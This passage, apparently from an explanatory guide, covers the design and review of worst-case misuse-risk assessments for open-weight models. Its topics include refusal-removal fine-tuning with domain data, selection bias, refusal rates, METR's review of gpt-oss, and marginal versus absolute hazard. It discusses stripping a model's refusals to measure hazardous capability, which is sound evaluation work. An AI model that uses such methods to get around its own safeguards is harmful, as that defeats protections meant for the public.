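Published assessments don't show how the ratio or order of refusal-removal and domain data affects the result. Wallace and colleagues included compliance data in their biology mixture but describe only one mixture. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding neutral text to biology training didn't make the training more effective, but that finding concerns the ratio of neutral text to biology data and doesn't involve refusals.

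A ratio or order that works well for mathematics or film trivia may not give the worst case in virology. A hazard score depends on both the answer rate and accuracy, and the same change can affect them differently. In the studies of harmless topics, the best arrangement also changed with the amount of data, its format and the number of passes.

### Showing how much the choices matter

Without evidence for choosing a ratio and order in advance, an assessor has to show how much the result depends on them. Three ratios in each of three orders make nine combinations. Training each combination three times, to account for differences between random seeds, takes 27 runs.

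A smaller plan starts with one central version, such as both kinds of data mixed at a middle ratio. The assessor then trains four more versions, one with a lower ratio, one with a higher ratio, and one for each of the two sequential orders. With three runs per version, this takes 15 runs instead of 27. However, it can't show whether the effect of the ratio depends on the order. For example, a small amount of compliance data might be enough at the end of training but not at the beginning, because later training could cancel its effect.

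The assessor can first look for such problems in a stand-in experiment that takes few resources, then use the full domain data only for the arrangements whose results differed. The stand-in experiment can show whether the procedure detects forgetting or returning refusals, but not which arrangement will be worst in a hazardous field.

Testing after every training stage makes the results easier to explain. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured harmful compliance after each task but measured refusals of harmless requests only at the end, so their data can't show at which stage the refusals increased. For the piano model, the answer rate and corrected score at each stage would show whether a low final score came from the model forgetting facts or from it refusing again.

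The result also depends on when training stops. In the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, models generally became more harmful during the first two passes through harmless data, then less harmful in later ones. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended up about as harmful as they had been at the start. With the same data in the same proportions, an assessor would have reported a clear loss of safety after two passes but almost none after five.

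The report should give the results for every arrangement, including those that lowered the score. If raw scores range from 30% to 45% depending on the order, and the manuals appeared to add 10 points, readers need the whole range to see that the order mattered more than the manuals.

### Why the highest of many runs is too high

If an assessor looking for the worst case picks the arrangement with the highest score on the final test, that score will usually be too high. Chance affects every score, and the highest one is more likely to have been raised by chance than lowered by it.

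Suppose ten versions of the piano model would all score 50% on an unlimited supply of questions, and the test has 100 questions. The standard error is then 5 points. The expected highest score is above 50% by roughly

c × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the versions' errors and c depends on how many versions there are. It is 1.16 for five versions, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty, if the errors follow a normal distribution. If each version answers different questions, ρ is zero and the highest score averages 57.7%. If they answer the same questions and ρ is 0.5, it averages 55.4%. None of the versions is better than the others in either case.

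This can also distort how much of the result is attributed to the domain data. An assessor might try ten mixtures for the version trained on both kinds of data, keep the best, and compare it with a single run of the refusal-removed model. The manuals would then appear to add about 5 points even if the model learned nothing from them. Each version in the comparison needs the same number of attempts and the same rule for choosing among them.

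Some of the highest-scoring run's advantage may be real, because training runs vary, and a misuser could also train several models and keep the best. Suppose the ten versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and they answer the same 100 questions as before. The highest score will then be about 6.3 points above average, but only about 1.5 of those points will be a real advantage that the misuser would benefit from.

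The assessor can separate a real advantage from luck by choosing among the runs with one set of questions and computing the published score with a separate set. On average, the second score reflects the real advantage but not the luck. Repeating the chosen arrangement with new random seeds also helps, but it doesn't replace the new questions, because an arrangement that happened to suit the original questions may suit them again.

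In a related proposal, Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that before measuring safety, researchers should choose training settings by performance on held-out questions from the task the model is learning, rather than arbitrarily. For the piano model, this would mean choosing the settings for training on the manuals by accuracy on a separate set of piano questions. The assessor would still have to check the answer rate, since the most accurate version might also refuse more.

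When a test is small, setting aside some of its questions to choose among the runs makes the final score less precise. Splitting 100 questions in half would leave 50 for the final score and raise its standard error from 5 percentage points to about 7. The assessor can avoid this by choosing among the runs with other questions from the same field, even if they are easier or less realistic, and saving all 100 for a single final test.

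## Reviewing and reporting an assessment

A reviewer of a worst-case assessment usually has the published report but not the altered weights or the training data. They can still check a good deal, much of it with simple arithmetic. It helps to start with the misuser the assessor had in mind and end with the claim about cause, because it relies on everything before it.

For each fault, the reviewer should also ask whether it made the model look too capable or too weak. If the developer concluded that the model is safe to release, the first kind of fault matters little, but the second could overturn that conclusion.

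### The assumed misuser and budget

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that developers often leave their assumptions about the misuser unstated or describe them inconsistently. The paper proposes stating six attributes before testing: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. It compares this to the analysis plan that medical researchers write before a trial. An assessor who has written down the misuser's budget can't lower it unnoticed after seeing a worrying score.

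Wallace and colleagues state their misuser's expertise, infrastructure, data access and computing budget. They don't say how many people are involved or how much time is available, although both affect how much domain data a group could collect.

An assessment may be unreliable if the assessor used far less than the budget it assumes. If a report assumes a misuser with a million dollars but describes one short training run, a small gain from the piano manuals is weak evidence of what that misuser could achieve.

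The person who trains the model may also not be the person who misuses it. OpenAI's High level in biology concerns help for novices, but its experiments assume that the misuser is a skilled engineer. Such an engineer could train the model and post the new weights online, and a novice would then only have to download them. METR notes that its review of the gpt-oss method did not cover a similar case, in which a biology start-up retrains the model extensively and releases the result for others to use. Assessors should report whether their assessment covers such cases.

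### Versions and refusal rates

A sound report lists every version of the model, describes the data and tools each one had, and gives all their scores on the same tests. If a version is missing from a chart, the report should explain why. For example, OpenAI gives no score for its cybersecurity-trained gpt-oss on the college-level challenges because the model had trained on them. Reporting a version only on the tests where it did well is more suspicious.

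A report should give the refusal rate for each version of the model on each test, before and after fine-tuning. A single overall rate can hide a problem. For example, after compliance training, a piano model might refuse almost none of a general set of forbidden requests but still refuse a fifth of the questions about piano tuning.

| Version | Answer rate on tuning questions | Refusal-corrected score | Raw score |
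|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance data only | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Both kinds of data | 98% | 50% | 49% |

The score rose 9 points with the manuals because the first version still refused questions that mattered. Accuracy on the questions the model answered hasn't changed, so the gain doesn't show added skill.

Readers can also use the three columns to check that the assessor's figures are consistent. If a report gives an answer rate of 60%, a corrected score of 50% and a raw score of 40%, something is wrong, because the raw score should be 60% of 50%, which is 30%. The assessor may have given points to some responses labelled as refusals, or used one judge to count refusals and another to count right answers.

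### Scores, ratio and order

Readers need to see each score with the number of questions, the number of attempts at each, the rule for counting a success, and an interval labeled with the kind of variation it covers. Rounded scores can reveal missing details. For example, a model that answers 40 questions once each can score 40% (16 right) or 42.5% (17 right), but not 41%. If the reported score is 41%, the assessor probably averaged several attempts or dropped some questions, and should have disclosed that.

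Another sign of a fault is that the assessment reports "no effect" when its test had too few questions to detect an effect large enough to matter.

Assessors should report the result for every combination of data ratio and training order they tried, and explain how they chose among them. Reviewers should question a report that presents a single mixture without stating how many others were tried, or one whose final score comes from the same questions used to choose the mixture.

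The cybersecurity work in the gpt-oss paper is a good example of keeping the final test separate from the data used to decide when to stop training. Wallace and colleagues made that decision by testing on Cybench, a public set of challenges, after removing those that overlapped with their other sets. They kept the professional challenges for the final test.

In biology, the training data was less separate from the final tests, because the researchers built training exercises for finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, a skill the tests also measured. These exercises could have raised the model's score by more than they raised its underlying skill. But the model still scored below the experts, and if its score was inflated, its actual skill would be even further below theirs. The inflation would matter more to someone using the score to estimate how much a model can learn from biology data.

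### The claim about cause

The reviewer can now compare the wording of the conclusion with the versions the assessor actually tested.

| Claim | What the reader should find in the report |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning raised the piano score | Scores for the released model and the version trained on both kinds of data |
| Removing refusals raised it | A refusal-removed model, with evidence that its skill didn't change |
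| Piano manuals raised it further | Almost no refusals before or after the manuals, with the same tools and amount of training |
| The manuals taught new facts | All of the above, with a larger gain on facts in the manuals than on facts left out |
| The two kinds of data reinforced each other | All four versions, compared on a named scale |

The most common sign of a fault is a verb that claims more than the comparison supports. For example, "the manuals taught the model to tune pianos" needs much more evidence than "the model scored higher after training on the manuals". Words such as "mostly" and "partly" also need numbers. If a report says that most of a gain came from removing refusals, it should give both the total gain and the gain from removing refusals alone, so that readers can check the claim.

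### METR's review of gpt-oss

METR's October 2025 account of its review shows what an outside reviewer can add. Before the release, OpenAI gave METR and other reviewers an early draft of its paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of a fine-tuned o4-mini. The reviewers then questioned the researchers.

The scope was narrow. OpenAI wanted recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain.

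METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Seven were about getting more capability out of the model, six about further tests, three about missing information and one about safeguards. Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baselines on the other three biology tests, so the ProtocolQA result could have determined whether a model counted as High.

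The review led OpenAI to fix an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, and to retest all the models. OpenAI also added the training data on faulty procedures in response to a recommendation.

One of METR's urgent recommendations was to report refusal rates before and after fine-tuning, separating refusals from lack of capability. METR counted this as implemented after OpenAI supplied charts that include the refusal-removed model and details of its training. But the paper's main text mostly describes refusal rates in words, for example stating that only one biology test drew substantial refusals. A table of refusal rates for each model version and test would have answered METR more directly.

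OpenAI rejected another reviewer proposal, which was to calculate a score for a misuser who does most of a task with a closed model and switches to an open one whenever the closed model refuses. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse its tests, with one exception, because most of the tests are harmless stand-ins for malicious tasks, so the score would reveal little about real ones. That's a fair reply, but it also means that the tests can't measure how much an open model would help someone whose requests closed models refuse.

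METR and OpenAI disagreed mainly over thresholds. METR asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, such as which expert baselines it would have to beat. OpenAI answered that it judges this holistically, based on test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It didn't say what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them.

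The model card does call one expert score, 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, an indicative threshold. But a reader can't tell how many such scores a model would have to beat, or whether beating them would be conclusive. Suppose a piano model scores 50% and the developer calls this safe because the threshold is 55%. That claim means very little unless the developer set the threshold before the test. METR would prefer developers to publish thresholds and not change them for each new model. As a compromise, it suggests that they share updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before any test that uses them.

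The two organisations' counts also differ. METR reports that OpenAI indicated it had adopted 9 of the 17 recommendations, but the rows of METR's table add up to 8 (5 on drawing out capability, 2 on further tests, 1 on information and none on safeguards). METR doesn't explain the difference. It is most likely due to the recommendation on criteria, which METR considered only partially addressed, while OpenAI lists a clarification of its criteria among the changes it made. The 9 of 17 is easy to confuse with another 9 in the model card, according to which OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations from all its outside reviewers, including 9 of the 12 that they had marked as urgent.

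METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says that it removed, at OpenAI's request, a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, but that its conclusions didn't change. Its review is therefore a useful outside check on the method, but not a fully independent one.

### How other developers compare

Despite its gaps, OpenAI's assessment is much more detailed than usual. In a May 2026 RAND review, Paskov and colleagues found that only one of 37 open-weight model families met all four of their proposed practices, and most met none. They argue that existing practices, which developers largely designed for closed models, don't account for the distinct risks of open ones.

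The count measures how developers test their models, not how dangerous the models are. A weak model may be harmless even if nobody tested it properly. But if most developers follow none of the practices, the lack of worrying results is poor evidence that their models are safe. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly finds that safety practices differ widely between developers, and that there is no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model's weights.

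Since August 2025, the European Union has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them. In *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluations should give meaningful information about risk without being too burdensome. A reviewer who can make only one request of a small developer should probably ask for a refusal-removed version of the model, because it takes little compute to train and results are hardest to attribute without it.

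### Rival models that nobody fine-tuned

Developers often argue that releasing a model adds little danger because similar models are already available. They support this by comparing the new model with those models, but the result depends heavily on which ones have had worst-case fine-tuning.

| Piano model | As released | After worst-case fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 30% | 60% |
| Existing rival | 45% | 50% |

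A misuser who fine-tuned both models would find the new one 10 points better. If the two are compared as released, the new model is 15 points behind, so its release looks harmless. If the developer fine-tunes only its own model, the new model appears to lead by 15 points, which overstates its lead by 5.

Wallace and colleagues compared their fine-tuned model with rivals they had not fine-tuned, because they lacked the capacity to fine-tune them all. This is a cautious comparison for a developer claiming that its model adds little, since the claim is fairly safe if an untuned rival still matches the fine-tuned model. But if the fine-tuned model does better, a reader can't tell how much of the lead is due to the fine-tuning.

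Casper and colleagues note that the computing needed for fine-tuning makes it especially hard to test large numbers of models for tampering. An assessor can save money by removing refusals from all the comparison models and giving the full domain training only to the strongest one. The comparison also needs the same tools and tests throughout. Zhang points out that estimates of added risk require a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish.

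The baseline also goes out of date. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then had to add Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out partway through the work. SecureBio had finished its tests by then, so its results don't include the two newer models. In cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The institute says it may slightly underestimate the open models because it didn't tune them for its tests. A report should give the date of its baseline and name the models in it.

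### A small increase and a low hazard

Marginal hazard is the danger a release adds beyond that of models people can already get. Absolute hazard is how dangerous the model is, regardless of what else is available. A model can have a large absolute hazard but a small marginal one if other available models are dangerous too.

Suppose the best open piano model scores 40%, and everyone agrees that 60% would be too dangerous. Each new release beats the previous best by 3 percentage points. Every developer can truthfully report a small increase, but the seventh release scores 61%. Wallace and colleagues warn about this pattern and say that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

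Marginal hazard is still relevant to what a single release would change. If an equally capable model is already on thousands of computers, withholding a new one doesn't remove the old one. But marginal hazard doesn't show that the resulting level of danger is acceptable, and a developer who relies on it is also relying on earlier developers' decisions.

Equal scores don't guarantee zero marginal hazard either. Wallace and colleagues mention that models may differ in how often they make things up and in how easy they are to run or fine-tune. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor, so people who couldn't run a bigger model with the same score could gain a skill from it.

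Absolute hazard is harder to establish, partly because the thresholds are unpublished. Zhang cites machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A low worst-case score is evidence about the attacks the assessor tried, and someone with better data or a better method might get a higher score.

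### What to publish and what to withhold

Readers can check most of what this sequence covers without the altered weights or the training data. They need the scores and refusal rates for each version, the number of questions and attempts, the tools, and an explanation of how the assessor chose among runs. Results for each question would be even better, because readers could then compare versions question by question, which is more precise. The assessor can replace the questions with code numbers, so that readers can learn that two versions differed on question 17 without seeing its text.

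Wallace and colleagues kept the fine-tuned weights private and described their training only in general terms. They considered whether even this description would help people misuse models, and decided that the benefits of transparency outweighed that risk.

The case for withholding is strongest for weights trained on domain data. Releasing them would give a misuser the results of expert data collection and expensive computing that they would otherwise have to do themselves. Releasing a refusal-removed model helps a misuser less, since other people already make and share such versions of many open models, but it still saves some work. Detailed training data and settings could help someone repeat the training. Hazardous test questions may contain sensitive information, and later models may be trained on any published test, which would make their scores on it hard to interpret.

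By contrast, Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous science of open-weight risk needs openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights. Hossain and colleagues describe a reproducibility crisis in work on tamper resistance, where studies differ in their attacks, their assumptions about the misuser and their measures. Secrecy also makes a weak effort hard to spot. If the assessor trained the model badly, the domain data will appear to add nothing, and readers won't be able to tell why from a table of final scores.

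In August 2026, Tech Policy Press reported that the US government's voluntary safety review of new models apparently excluded open-weight ones. The developer's own report may therefore be the only assessment of an open-weight model that the public sees before its release, which can't be reversed.

There is a much stronger case for publishing full results than for publishing the means of reproducing them. Giving outside reviewers private access can partly make up for withholding those means. METR could judge OpenAI's training data because it saw a detailed description that the public didn't. A reviewer with more time could rerun tests on the altered model under the developer's supervision. The reviewer should be free to publish criticism, and the report should say what they saw and who approved their text.

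An assessor can also publish everything from a stand-in experiment. If the subject is an invented piano maker, releasing the altered weights, training data, settings and questions endangers nobody. Other researchers could then repeat the experiment and check whether the assessor's method separates recovered facts from newly taught ones, even though they will never see the data from the hazardous field.
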